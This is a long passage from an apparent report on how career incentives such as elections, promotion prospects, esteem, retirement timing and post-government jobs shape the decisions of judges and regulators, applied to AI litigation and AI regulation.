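In the best-known study of this kind, the political scientists Gregory Huber and Sanford Gordon looked at 22,095 criminal cases in Pennsylvania in the 1990s and found that judges gave longer sentences as their own elections approached. They attributed at least 1,818 years of prison time to this effect, or about a month per case. They argue that voters know little about most sentences but are more likely to notice one that seems too light than one that seems too heavy. A judge who wants to keep her seat therefore has a reason to be harsh, much as Marsh had a reason to refuse when she would be blamed only for a disaster.

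Pennsylvania judges come up for election in different years, so a general trend towards harsher sentencing is unlikely to explain the pattern. But prosecutors and defence lawyers could be part of the explanation, because they may change which cases they settle and which they bring before a judge if they expect her to be harsher before an election.

In Japan, judges' careers depend on people inside the court system. Judges join a national judiciary that moves them between posts, some much more desirable than others. Aney, Dam and Ko (2017), in *Jobs for Justice(s)*, cite evidence from Mark Ramseyer and Eric Rasmusen that judges who ruled against the governing party received worse assignments when they transferred. These may have been weaker judges who would have had worse careers anyway. Ramseyer and Rasmusen adjusted for indicators of ability and effort, but such indicators are rough. Like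 the American promotion data, their study is better evidence of rewards and punishments than of how judges react to them.

Aney and colleagues' own study, of the Supreme Court of India, examines both the justices' rulings and the government jobs they get after retiring. Indian justices must retire on their 65th birthday and may not practise law in court afterwards. The national government is the largest employer of former justices, and competition for its most prestigious posts is fierce. A justice who retires at least a year before the next election can hope for a job from the government whose cases she has been deciding. One who retires just before the election has less reason to please the government, because it may soon be out of office.

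The researchers collected the court's cases involving the government from 1999 to 2014 and compared how these two groups of justices ruled in politically important cases and in ordinary ones. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose justices who retire well before an election rule for the government in 60 percent of ordinary cases and 70 percent of important ones. Those who retire just before an election do so in 60 and 63 percent. Support for the government is then 10 percentage points higher in important cases for the first group and 3 points higher for the second, so the estimated effect of the possible job is the difference, 7 points.

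This design handles the common objections better than most. A justice who favours the government for ideological reasons would do so whatever her date of birth. Senior justices made the appointments during this period, and the government had no active role. A computer assigned ordinary cases to pairs of justices at random, and the researchers left out larger panels because the chief justice picks their members. The main remaining assumption is that no other difference between early and late retirees affects their rulings specifically in important cases. If some late retirees hoped for a job from the next government and expected the same party to win, the study would underestimate the effect.

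Aney and colleagues found that justices with the prospect of a later job were more likely to rule for the government in important cases, and that the effect came from the justices who wrote the judgments. Those who had decided more important cases in the government's favour were also more likely to get prestigious jobs, particularly from governments led by the Congress party. The second finding is weaker because a government may simply think such justices are better suited to the work. The researchers describe the pattern as corruption, but stress that their evidence is statistical and cannot show that any particular justice traded a ruling for a job.

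### Talk of auditions in 2026

Several American appeals judges drew similar suspicions in 2026. A *Washington Post* story, republished in the American Bar Association's *ABA Journal* as *There are no Supreme Court vacancies*, described provocative opinions that many lawyers saw as auditions for President Trump. In July, Datoc and Lim (2026) reported in *Trump already has a short list in case of a Supreme Court vacancy* that Trump had several candidates in mind but that White House staff were in no hurry to narrow the list.

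James Ho, one of the judges in the *Post* story, defended birthright citizenship in 2006 and 2011. After Trump's re-election in 2024, Ho said in an interview that the children of "invading aliens" were not entitled to it. Josh Blackman, the law professor who interviewed him, told Bloomberg Law that Ho wasn't auditioning for the Supreme Court and that the subject came up because of an opinion Ho had recently written. Ho has also said publicly that his wife's legal practice could create conflicts of interest if he joined the Court, which a judge seeking the seat would have reason not to publicize.

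The other possible nominees listed in Bloomberg Law's *Judges Jockey for Potential Trump Supreme Court Appointment* include Neomi Rao and Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit, which ruled on the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic. Being on such a list gives a judge an incentive but isn't evidence that she acted on it. The article also notes that some people think the judges accused of auditioning are doing their jobs as they would anyway.

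These stories can't show which view is right, because reporters pick the most striking opinions and have no comparison group of similar judges without prospects of promotion. Conservative judges may also write conservative opinions because they believe them. Neil Gorsuch's record fits both explanations. As an appeals judge in 2016, he wrote the majority opinion in a case and also a separate opinion attacking the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts deferred to agencies' readings of unclear laws. A former Senate lawyer told the *Post* that people generally think this helped Gorsuch win Trump's nomination. But Gorsuch also voted to overturn the doctrine in 2024, when he was already on the Supreme Court and had no higher court to aim for.

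If judges start auditioning before a seat opens, as the reporting suggests, studies that compare vacancies with other periods will understate the effect of ambition, because judges' behaviour outside vacancies already reflects it. Incentives may also have changed since the data in these studies ended. In 2017, the Senate began allowing a simple majority to end debate on Supreme Court nominees, so a candidate no longer needs support from the other party. The law professor Daniel Epps told the *Post* that nominees used to have to impress supporters without offending critics too much.

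### What carries over to AI cases

Career incentives should be stronger in AI cases for three reasons. These cases attract attention, so a judge can expect the people who influence promotions to notice a ruling. Many raise new questions, which gives judges more discretion, as in the sentencing cases of 1988. The federal government is also often a party. It defended the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic and opposed the claim to machine authorship that the Supreme Court declined to hear.

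The government's involvement matters because the best-supported American result concerns judges' votes for the government, and the Indian study suggests a similar pattern. A judge who wants to please the government would uphold its restrictions on an AI developer, but she would also uphold its decision to leave a model unrestricted if a safety group sued. Ambition therefore doesn't make judges cautious about AI in general. In the authorship case, such a judge would have ruled against recognizing the machine as an author.

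It is harder to predict what an ambitious federal judge would do in a lawsuit between private parties, because the president may have no known view on whether, for example, a chatbot company should pay a grieving family. In Davidson and colleagues' data, trial judges who ruled for large corporations were no more likely to be promoted, so a federal trial judge has no obvious career reason to favour a large AI developer. An elected state judge might worry more about ruling against the family, since voters who hear about the case may notice leniency towards the company more readily than excessive harshness. No study has tested this for AI, and Huber and Gordon's evidence comes from criminal sentencing, where voters' preferences are probably clearer.

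The effect on outcomes is also likely to be smaller than on individual votes. Few appeals judges are contenders, and each normally sits with two colleagues. Suppose a contender's chance of voting for the government rises from 27 to 40 percent during a vacancy, while each colleague independently votes for it 27 percent of the time. The colleagues disagree with each other in about 39 percent of cases, and the contender's vote decides the result only in those cases. The government's chance of winning rises by about 5 percentage points rather than 13. A trial judge rules alone, so any shift in her view changes the result directly, at least until an appeal.

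## Court records: esteem, retirement and legacy

Most federal judges will never contend for a higher court, and they have life tenure, so nobody decides whether to reappoint them. Many still write long opinions that no rule requires. They may want to get the law right or see their political views prevail, and some enjoy the work. They may also care what others think of them.

### Whose approval judges want

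*Judges and Their Audiences* (Baum 2006) develops that last explanation. Baum, a political scientist, argues that judges want approval for its own sake, so audiences influence them much more widely than they would if judges wanted only good law or good policy. In that case, a judge would worry about Congress only because it could undo her ruling. According to a 2007 review of the book, judges want to be liked and to keep their self-esteem as much as other people do.

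The audiences Baum considers include court colleagues, the public, the other branches of government, social and professional groups, policy groups and the news media. These audiences can want different things. In the same AI case, a judge whose friends advise technology companies may feel the opposite pressure from one whose friends work for consumer groups.

One of Baum's chapters covers the "Greenhouse effect", the idea that Republican-appointed justices drift leftwards to win praise from liberal journalists and law professors. It is named after Linda Greenhouse, who reported on the Supreme Court for *The New York Times*. In *The Company They Keep* (2019), Neal Devins and Baum extend this idea, arguing that justices respond more to the elites around them than to the general public, and that conservative justices now have their own elite network. But a justice can also drift because the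 Court's cases have changed or because she has changed her mind.

Choi and Gulati note in *Mr. Justice Posner?* that the media sometimes cover a prominent case but rarely the judge who decided it. A judge who hears a lawsuit against a famous AI company may be an exception. Claire Lim, James Snyder and David Strömberg (2015) studied the effect of press coverage using about 1.5 million criminal sentences from state courts. They relied on the fact that newspapers cover a judge more when their readers live in her district. Coverage led to longer sentences for violent crimes from judges who faced nonpartisan elections, but had no clear effect on appointed judges or those who ran on a party ticket. This suggests that the press influences judges partly through voters, so the study is weak evidence about judges with life tenure.

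### A judge's reputation and the court's

In *Reputation, Information and the Organization of the Judiciary*, Garoupa and Ginsburg distinguish a judge's own reputation from that of the judiciary as a whole. Judges produce law as a team, so outsiders often can't tell how much one judge contributed. The judiciary's reputation affects whether people obey rulings and how much money and respect courts get, while a judge's own reputation affects her standing among her colleagues.

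A judge's reputation can conflict with the court's. A dissent, for example, may make a judge better known but weaken the court's authority. *Courts of Good and Ill Repute*, George and Gulati's review of Garoupa and Ginsburg's later book, recounts the book's example of Chief Justice John Marshall, under whom the Supreme Court spoke with a single voice at a time when people did not hold courts in high regard. The book also discusses Chief Justice John Roberts's 2012 vote to uphold President Obama's health care law, which his policy views should have led him to reject. The vote seems to have strengthened both his reputation and the Court's. By contrast, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor later said that the Court should have stayed out of *Bush v. Gore*, which decided the 2000 presidential election, because the case had damaged the Court's reputation.

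The way a country organizes its courts partly determines which reputation matters more. Japan recruits judges young, moves them between posts and often leaves their opinions unsigned, while the United States appoints people who already have established reputations. An American judge therefore has more to gain personally from a memorable opinion about AI.

George and Gulati like much of the book but question whether the theory holds together, and note that most of its evidence is case studies. Roberts may simply have thought the law was constitutional. Epstein and Knight describe a related theory that courts write vaguely when they expect officials to defy them, because open defiance of a clear order would reveal how little power courts have. The evidence on this point is more systematic. A later study found that Supreme Court justices do adjust the clarity of their opinions to the risk of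 noncompliance.

### What trial judges publish

Trial judges can choose whether to explain a decision in a published opinion. Choi, Gulati and Posner (2012) studied this choice in *What Do Federal District Judges Want?*, using data from 2001 and 2002. They concluded that trial judges try to minimize their workload while maximizing their reputation and chance of promotion. (Posner here is Eric Posner, a law professor, not Richard Posner, the judge.)

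The evidence comes from differences between circuits, the regions that each appeals court covers. Where the appeals judges mostly share the same politics, trial judges can better predict which rulings will survive an appeal. They publish more, and the appeals court upholds more of their decisions. Where the appeals judges are politically divided, trial judges publish fewer but better opinions, apparently to avoid reversal. But circuits also differ in other ways, and a judge could write a well-regarded opinion to gain either esteem or promotion. In *The Role of Competence in Promotions from the Lower Federal Courts* (2015), the same researchers found that presidents give little weight to competence when promoting judges. That would make esteem the likelier motive, but Davidson and colleagues found that judges who published more had better odds of promotion.

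Counts of opinions and citations are also imperfect measures of esteem. Varsava (2024) found that federal appeals courts were more likely to publish opinions by men than by women, and by white judges than by Black judges, with other factors held constant. Opinions by women and Black judges received fewer citations, but this gap disappeared once Varsava controlled for publication.

Choi and Gulati have since ranked appeals judges by similar measures. Lat's *Trump Judges Are High-Performing 'Mavericks,' New Study Claims* reports that Trump appointees took nine of the top 11 places for productivity. Four of the 11, including James Ho, had been mentioned as possible Supreme Court nominees. Above the Law's *Trump Judges Dominate Biden Judges in Performance* (2025) objected that the approach "rewards judges for being wrong both often and loudly." A high count shows that a judge is visible, but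 it does not show whether she wanted to be visible or why.

### Why appeals judges rarely dissent

In *Why (and When) Judges Dissent*, Epstein, Landes and Posner use "dissent aversion" to mean a judge's reluctance to dissent even when she disagrees with the majority. They found dissents in 62 percent of Supreme Court cases but only 2.6 percent of appeals court cases, or about 8 percent if only published appeals decisions are counted.

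Part of the gap exists because nine justices have more chances to disagree than three appeals judges. But the researchers calculate that a larger panel would only about double the chance of a dissent, while the actual rate is about seven times as high.

A dissent makes extra work for colleagues, as the length of majority opinions shows. In a sample of 1,025 appeals decisions, the majority opinion averaged 4,733 words when someone dissented and 3,354 when nobody did. Dissents are more common in difficult cases, which need longer opinions anyway, but a dissent still added about 1,380 words after adjusting for factors such as whether the court reversed the decision below.

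The rewards of dissenting seem small. In Supreme Court cases with one dissenting opinion, the Court's later decisions cited the dissent 0.24 times on average and the majority opinion 7.8 times. The Court never cited 175 of the 206 dissents. A few dissents eventually become law, so a judge hoping for lasting fame might still think one worth writing. Epstein and Knight also cite three studies that suggest dissents have larger benefits.

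An example from the dissent study shows how much disagreement can stay hidden. Suppose Republican presidents appointed five judges on an appeals court and Democratic presidents appointed seven. If panels are random, a Republican appointee sits with two Democratic appointees in 38 percent of her cases. If she disagrees with them 40 percent of the time and always says so, she dissents in about 15 percent of her cases overall. If she dissents in only a quarter of those disagreements, that falls to less than 4 percent.

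Saving effort could explain much of this, and courts with heavier caseloads do have fewer dissents. But dissents are also rarer on courts with fewer judges, where the same people sit together more often and have more reason to stay on good terms. This supports the idea that judges care about their colleagues' goodwill. Persuasion also matters. In a review of the book by Epstein and colleagues, Judge Douglas Ginsburg of the D.C. Circuit described judges reasoning together to narrow their differences. A doubtful judge may wait to see whether the majority writes an opinion she can join.

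The D.C. Circuit's two-to-one ruling on Anthropic was therefore unusual in having a dissent. That court had the lightest caseload per judge in the 1990 data, about half the average, which should make dissenting easier.

### Choosing when to retire

A judge's influence can outlast her career if a like-minded president picks her successor. Federal judges have considerable control over which president does so because they choose when to leave.

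Judges also have a financial reason to leave at a particular time. Under the "Rule of 80", a judge aged 65 or over qualifies for a pension equal to her full salary once her age and years of service total 80. She can then resign and earn money elsewhere, or take "senior status", which usually means a lighter caseload. Either choice lets the president appoint a new judge.

*The Law and Policy of Judicial Retirement* (Choi, Gulati and Posner, 2011) followed 596 federal trial judges from 2000 to 2010. Around the time judges qualified for the full pension, they left active service at about 12 times the usual rate. The pension especially affected judges who published little. The researchers also concluded that some judges time their departure for political reasons, but that harder-working and more able judges respond less to both money and politics.

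Voluntary departures jumped in 2009, when Barack Obama succeeded George W. Bush. About 17 percent of those in the study came that year, compared with 8 to 11 percent in each year from 2001 to 2008 and about 6 percent in 2010. There were about 237 in total, so the jump amounts to fewer than 20 extra judges. Some of those judges could have just happened to qualify for their pensions that year. For example, a judge whom President Clinton appointed at age 50 in 1994 would have qualified in 2009 whoever was president.

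Earlier studies conflict on whether judges time their departures to suit their party. Three published between 1990 and 2000 found that trial judges did, but Choi and colleagues consider the methods open to criticism. Work from 2004 to 2006 with better models found little sign of this, and one author instead found that pensions had strong effects. A 2010 study found political timing only among judges who already qualified for a pension. Research on appeals judges and Supreme Court justices is also mixed.

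Choi and colleagues also cite a survey in which 16 percent of judges acknowledged that politics influenced when they took senior status, while 81 percent denied it and the rest were unsure. Some may not have wanted to admit it, but Judge U.W. Clemon did in a resignation letter to Obama, writing that he had delayed retiring "so that you would appoint my replacement." Judge Frederic Block wrote that what mattered was whether his successor would be excellent. He left active service after learning that the two candidates for his seat were people he admired, one of them his former clerk.

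Even clear evidence that judges time their retirements for political reasons would not prove that concern for their legacy motivates them. A judge may want a like-minded successor because she cares about the law or her party, even if she doesn't expect to be remembered.

### Why legacy is hard to measure

Unlike vacancies and elections, which happen on known dates, the wish to be remembered may be present throughout a judge's career, leaving no period without that incentive for comparison.

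It is also unclear which rulings the incentive favours. Garoupa and Ginsburg mention Coke, Blackstone and Holmes as judges whose reputations lasted long after their deaths, and a judge who hopes to join them may want to make novel rulings. The first judge to recognize an AI as an author could expect to appear in textbooks, as judges who recognized animals or rivers as legal persons have. But Rasmusen (1994), in *Judicial Legitimacy as a Repeated Game*, shows why the wish to influence future judges can encourage restraint. Later judges may follow a judge's rulings only if the courts still seem legitimate, so ruling by her personal views now could reduce her influence later. Restraint is only one of the model's many possible outcomes.

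To be testable, a claim that judges seek a legacy therefore has to predict something more specific than a bold or a cautious ruling.

A judge who writes mainly to win promotion should put in less effort once her chances are gone, while one who writes for posterity should keep going or even do more. Johnson, Stidham and colleagues, in *To Publish or Not Publish*, report that older trial judges publish more and that they found no sign that judges publish to advertise themselves for promotion. This fits a legacy incentive, but older judges also have more experience and may get more out of writing. The 1988 sentencing rulings suggest that promotion does matter, since judges with better prospects wrote more opinions. Choi and colleagues' retirement data include both publications and departure dates, but they cover publications only in 2001 and 2002, so they can't show how a judge's writing changed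 in her last years.

The other prediction is that judges who care about legacy will write more than their cases need. For example, a trial judge who could dismiss a claim against an AI company on a procedural ground might add 40 pages on whether machines can have rights. Boyd, in *Opinion writing in the federal district courts*, examined civil cases that ended in 18 trial courts between 2000 and 2006, and linked opinion writing to legal, hierarchical and institutional factors. *Docketology, District Courts, and Doctrine* covers a thousand cases and records every action the judge took. Such data are useful because they include decisions that judges chose not to explain, which collections of published opinions leave out.

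Neither dataset isolates the desire for a legacy, because a judge may also write at length to persuade the appeals court or to show the losing side that she listened. Better evidence would be that judges near retirement with no hope of promotion write much more than colleagues randomly assigned the same kind of cases. Even then, they might be seeking esteem from readers they expect to meet at next year's conferences, rather than a legacy.

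### How large the effects might be

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer complained in 2000 that scholars neglected reputation and other ordinary self-interest in explaining judges' behaviour. In the title of his article, he called these motives the "inglorious determinants" of judging. A common reply is that law and ideology matter much more. *Judges as Altruistic Hierarchs* takes a milder position, accepting that prestige and reputation matter but arguing that they give an incomplete picture of judges.

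The effect of politics on rulings is a rough benchmark for the effect of esteem. *Political Appointments and Outcomes in Federal District Courts* (Hübert and Copus, 2021) examined about 70,000 civil rights cases before nearly 200 trial judges and found that Republican appointees favoured defendants by around 5 percentage points compared with Democratic appointees. Studies of esteem rarely produce a comparable figure, so there is little basis for saying that esteem has a smaller effect than politics.

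The two influences are also hard to separate. In another hypothetical example from the dissent study, an appeals court has ten Republican appointees and two Democratic ones. Each Democratic appointee would prefer the conservative outcome in 30 percent of cases. If she dissents only a quarter of the time when she disagrees, she votes for the conservative outcome in about 55 percent. Someone looking only at her votes would conclude that she was fairly conservative, when many of those votes came from her reluctance to dissent.

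Judges' behavior can also look self-interested when it is not. *Priming Ideology?* examined a random 5 percent of federal appeals cases from 1925 to 2002. Dissents and voting along party lines both doubled just before presidential elections, even though these judges never face voters. Berdejó and Chen considered career concerns and reputation unlikely explanations, and found evidence that the campaigns made judges more conscious of their political identities.

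## Employment records: regulators who move to industry

Many agency staff leave after a few years for better-paid work at firms they used to regulate, whereas federal judges can keep their jobs for life. Public records often show agency staff's decisions and later employers, so researchers can check whether one predicts the other. That lets them test whether the hope of a job makes officials more lenient (collusion) or more thorough (skill-building), though in Che's model it can do both.

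Regulators often move to industry in finance and medicine. Shive and Forster (2017) found that 31 percent of 994 publicly traded financial firms had at least one director or senior executive who used to work for a financial regulator. Bien and Prasad (2016) found that 15 of 55 medical reviewers who assessed cancer drugs for the US Food and Drug Administration between 2001 and 2010 later worked or consulted for drug companies. Neither figure shows how these people behaved as regulators. A bank may hire a former regulator because she went easy on it, or because it needs someone who understands the rules.

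### Evidence of leniency

The most detailed evidence comes from patents. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) matches about a million US patent applications to the examiners who decided them, and those examiners to their later employers. Examiners who leave usually join law firms that file applications for inventors. The cover sheet of each letter from the patent office lists both the law firm and the examiner, so each knows who the other is. An examiner with two years' experience earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a new patent attorney can earn as much as $160,000.

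Examiners granted 63 percent of the applications overall, but their grant rates were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher for the firms that later hired them. The 8.5-point figure compares decisions by the same examiner and adjusts for each firm's usual success rate, so it doesn't just reflect generous examiners or firms that file good applications. Examiners also couldn't choose easy applications from a favoured firm, because the office assigns applications roughly at random within each technical unit.

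This result has two weaknesses. The paper's sample sizes imply that fewer than 200 of the million applications came from a firm that later hired the examiner. An article from Chicago Booth also points out that cause and effect could run the other way, because a firm may hire an examiner after a good experience with her.

Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore looked at firms that did not hire the examiner but might have. Examiners who left were also about 4 to 7 percentage points more lenient towards other firms in their future employer's postal area. They favoured firms near their old universities too, where they tended to find work. Examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no such preference, so loyalty to a home region is an unlikely explanation. Future employers had an advantage of about 16 percentage points in years of strong private-sector hiring, compared with 7.4 points in weak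 years.

The favoured patents were also of lower quality. Later patents cited them 21 to 27 percent less often than others. They were also broader, because applicants typically add about 65 words of qualifying language to the broadest claim during review, and future employers added 11 to 14 fewer. These results are hard to explain unless job prospects affected decisions, but they don't require a secret deal. Tabakovic and Wollmann suggest that an examiner may avoid annoying someone she is about to ask for a job.

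Credit analysts, who judge how likely borrowers are to repay, show a similar but smaller bias. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) studied analysts who left rating agencies for companies they had rated. It compared their ratings with those of other agencies, since a real improvement in a company's finances should affect both. Before switching jobs, the analysts inflated their future employers' ratings but showed no sign of inflating those of other companies. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the effect as modest, at roughly 10 percent of a standard deviation in ratings.

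Employers may also choose people who already like them. The researcher Lourie found that stock analysts were unusually optimistic about companies that later hired them, but asked Chicago Booth why a company would hire someone who wasn't optimistic about it. An analyst who sincerely admires a company could both rate it highly and want to work there.

### Evidence of effort

Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, often leave for law firms that defend companies against it. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 SEC trial lawyers who worked on 284 accounting cases between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the study, 58 percent were still at the SEC and 31 percent had joined private law firms. It measured the lawyers' toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether the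 case also led to criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive.

Lawyers who later joined law firms won larger damages than their colleagues but did not differ on the other two measures. The pattern was clearer among those who joined firms that often fight the SEC. Lawyers who joined a firm at the 75th percentile of such experience had won 28 percent higher damages than those who joined a firm at the median, and their cases were about 7 percent more likely to involve criminal proceedings or charges against the chief executive.

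More able lawyers might both win more and get better jobs. deHaan and colleagues adjusted for some signs of ability, such as a degree from an Ivy League law school. They also argue that if ability were the whole explanation, good lawyers who left for other kinds of firm would have been tough as well, and they weren't. But specialist firms may be better at spotting the best SEC lawyers, so some doubt remains.

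A bigger limitation is that the study starts after the SEC has filed charges. An SEC lawyer's most valuable favour to a future employer might be never to charge its client. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog, told The New York Times that his group had found contacts between current and former SEC employees long before cases reached litigation. deHaan and colleagues tried to test for this indirectly. They reasoned that lawyers have less freedom to drop a case that attracts heavy press coverage, so a lenient lawyer would have to show leniency later, but they found that outcomes in these cases were no different.

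The published version, *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (2015), also found some leniency among SEC lawyers based in Washington and in cases where defence firms employed more former SEC lawyers. Lawyers in Washington have better access to the SEC's senior officials, so their connections may be a larger part of what they can offer an employer. That would give them less reason to show their skill in court.

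*The Job Rating Game* (Kempf 2019) provides stronger evidence that the hope of a job changes how hard people work. The study covers 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's and their 24,406 ratings of securitized debt (debt backed by pools of loans) from 2000 to 2009. About 27 percent of the analysts later joined a prestigious investment bank that arranged such deals. Kempf measured each analyst's accuracy using corrections that a separate Moody's team later made to the ratings. Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than their peers were 78 percent more likely to get a job at one of these banks, a difference of 5.5 percentage points.

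Good analysts might get good jobs whatever their motives, so Kempf followed the same analysts as their prospects changed. An analyst's prospects improved when banks were hiring, and also when people who had started in the same year but rated other products left for banks. When an analyst's chance of a bank job rose by one standard deviation, her accuracy improved by an estimated 38 to 44 percent.

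Kempf found favouritism too. Analysts who were optimistic about a particular bank's deals were more likely to get a job at that bank, though general optimism did not help them get hired. According to ProMarket, analysts who left were normally as accurate about their future employers as about other banks, but became less accurate about their future employers in their last year at Moody's. Kempf measured accuracy by comparing analysts with their colleagues, so the study would not reveal whether everyone at Moody's was too generous to the banks in these years.

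The evidence on bank regulators covers their job moves rather than their decisions. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, used the online CVs of more than 35,000 current and former regulators. Cochrane (2014) noted that about 10 percent of the sample moved between regulation and industry each year, and that the flow had doubled since the financial crisis.

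Lucca and colleagues found that more regulators left for industry when enforcement was intense. They attribute this to "regulatory schooling", meaning that banks value people who have learned the rules. If banks hired regulators to reward leniency, one would expect more to leave when enforcement was weak. The pattern therefore counts against rewards for leniency as the main reason for hiring. It doesn't rule them out in individual cases, because a bank facing strict enforcement needs more people who know the rules but could still prefer those who had treated it gently. Schooling could also harm the public, since regulators who expect to sell their knowledge of the rules have a reason to keep the rules complicated.

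### Why similar studies disagree

Much of the disagreement disappears if an official's work in general is kept separate from her treatment of the firm she later joins.

| Officials | Later employers | Work in general | Treatment of the later employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent examiners | Law firms that file applications | Patents cited 6–9% more often than colleagues' | More grants, and patents cited 21–27% less often |
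| Corporate credit analysts | Companies they rated | No sign of inflated ratings | Inflated ratings |
| Analysts of securitized debt | Banks that arranged the deals | More accurate than colleagues | Less accurate in the final year |
| SEC trial lawyers | Law firms that defend against the SEC | Larger damages | Not measured directly |
| Bank regulators | Banks | More departures when enforcement is intense | Not measured |

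An official can be better than her colleagues at most of her work and biased in a small part of it. This seems true of the patent examiners who left, although Tabakovic and Wollmann are reluctant to read much into the examiners' better overall performance, because those who leave may simply be more capable. A study that averages over all of an official's decisions will mostly measure her skill, and her favouritism will show up in a study of how she treats a single firm.

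It also matters whom a tough regulator hurts. When an SEC lawyer wins large damages, the defendant pays, not the law firm that may hire her. The firm might even gain, because companies that fear the SEC will pay more for a good defence. But when a patent examiner rejects an application, the law firm that may hire him has to justify its fees to a disappointed client.

Employers can reward only what they can see. Court files name the SEC's lawyers, and anyone can compare Moody's ratings with its later corrections, so able people in these jobs can impress many employers at once. A favour is usually obvious only to the firm that receives it. Officials should therefore have more to gain from skill, and relatively less from favours, when their work is public.

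The choice of officials to study could also matter. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, called the research on the SEC's enforcement staff inconclusive. They were more worried about the heads of the SEC's divisions, who may expose the agency to cultural biases, according to the summary in *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025). A division head who has spent years advising companies may share their view of a dispute without wanting anything from them. Records of later jobs would not reveal this. deHaan and colleagues did compare the results of SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms with those of other SEC lawyers and found no systematic difference, but they had only 195 observations.

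### Moves between government and AI companies

No comparable study exists for AI. The available evidence shows that people move between government and AI companies and that the two sides are often in contact, but not that this has changed any ruling.

The Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) gives the largest count, identifying more than 100 senior Biden officials who went on to work for AI companies or join their boards. The group's newsletter, *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026), counts 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic and nine at Meta. The Revolving Door Project is an advocacy group that wants to keep people with industry ties out of a future Democratic administration.

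The group searched for people who had made this move, so the total doesn't show what share of officials made it. The total also includes moves to investors, consultancies and lobby groups that focus on AI. The group accepts that the Trump administration's cuts may have pushed out some officials who had planned to stay. Most of the moves in the newsletter are into national security work, government sales or public policy. For example, Joel Meyer worked on the first AI task force at the Department of Homeland Security and now leads Anthropic's work with civilian federal agencies. Companies may want such people for their contacts and their knowledge of how agencies work, but that is little evidence of what they did in office.

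For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) conducted 17 interviews with experts on how the industry influences policy. They held the interviews in January and February 2024, when no government in the United States, Britain or the European Union was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. They didn't approach anyone then working for a company that developed such systems. Experts in 15 interviews pointed to agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions policymakers discuss, and those in 13 pointed to advocacy such as private meetings and dinners.

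The policy experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues disagreed about the revolving door. Some thought it was already widespread in Congress, while others did not yet see it as a major problem. One expected it to grow towards the scale seen in the defence industry, because a single line of an agency's interpretation could decide whether a company survived. Most did not think industry had captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues define capture strictly: industry influence has to cause an outcome that harms the public interest, so frequent contact alone doesn't qualify.

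Two of the experts independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French digital minister who went on to work with the AI company Mistral. According to Wei and colleagues, O then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted Mistral from requirements in the EU's AI Act. In this case a former official tried to influence current ones, whereas the employment studies examine whether officials favour a company before joining it. O had reportedly been critical of the technology industry while in government.

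Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 mechanisms by which companies may gain influence over regulation and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Ten instances involved the revolving door, with six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of the ten, a public official still had a stake in a company while in office, which is a direct financial interest as well as a possible career incentive.

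These counts depend heavily on the choice of articles. The revolving door appeared in 24 percent of the 25 articles that the researchers had collected because they dealt with capture, but in only 5 percent of the other 75, which came from a systematic search of Reuters coverage. Classifying the articles also took a lot of judgement. Two people read each article separately. At first they agreed completely on 21 articles and had no mechanism in common on 35, and they then settled their differences by discussion. Birhane and colleagues consider capture an emergency, but state that their data can't show whether any mechanism changed a regulatory outcome.

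Some reporting covers officials who entered government with ties to an AI investor. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes how Jason Matheny, a senior technology adviser in the Biden White House, brought in Ben Buchanan from a Georgetown University research centre that Matheny had founded. The centre got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy, whose main funders were the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. Buchanan helped shape limits on advanced chip exports to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep export controls.

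Buchanan told the newspaper that he had complied with all ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The newspaper acknowledged that such ties don't mean donors dictated anyone's views, since donors often support people who already agree with them. The limits also had a national security purpose, and Anthropic's letter came years after Buchanan joined the White House. The report doesn't show that Buchanan would have given different advice without these ties.

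### What may be different about AI

Pay is the most obvious difference. Suppose Marsh, the official deciding whether to release Kestrel, earns $200,000 a year, and a developer might pay her $1 million a year in salary and shares. Over four years, the new job would pay her $3.2 million more than her current one. If refusing to release the model cut her chance of an offer by 5 percentage points, the refusal would cost her $160,000 on average, or most of a year's salary. The same calculation for a patent examiner who hopes to go from $104,000 a year to $160,000 gives about $11,000.

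The figures for Marsh are invented. High pay strengthens whichever behaviour employers reward, which isn't always leniency. If careful testing raised Marsh's chance of an offer by 5 percentage points, it would be worth the same $160,000 to her. A developer that needs people to find dangerous flaws before release may well want to hire the tester who found the most. It has less reason to hire an official who delayed its product over a risk it considers imaginary.

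An official who expects part of her future pay from a company to be in shares would benefit if regulation stayed light after she left office. She might therefore resist a strict general rule, even if she treated every company fairly under existing rules.

Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, and an official who rules on these models may deal with all of them. A patent examiner can be strict with most law firms and still hope to join another, but an AI official who wants to be able to work for any of these companies may be lenient with all of them. A study like Tabakovic and Wollmann's could miss this leniency because it compares how the same official treats different firms. Rivalry might have the opposite effect, since a company could welcome an official who had been strict with its competitor.

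Secrecy may weaken a tester's incentive to show skill. CAISI, now called CAISSI, has stopped publishing its research, so a tester there can't build a public record as an SEC lawyer can. The developer whose model she tests may see how good she is, but its rivals probably won't, so her reputation depends more on that developer.

### The case for hiring from industry

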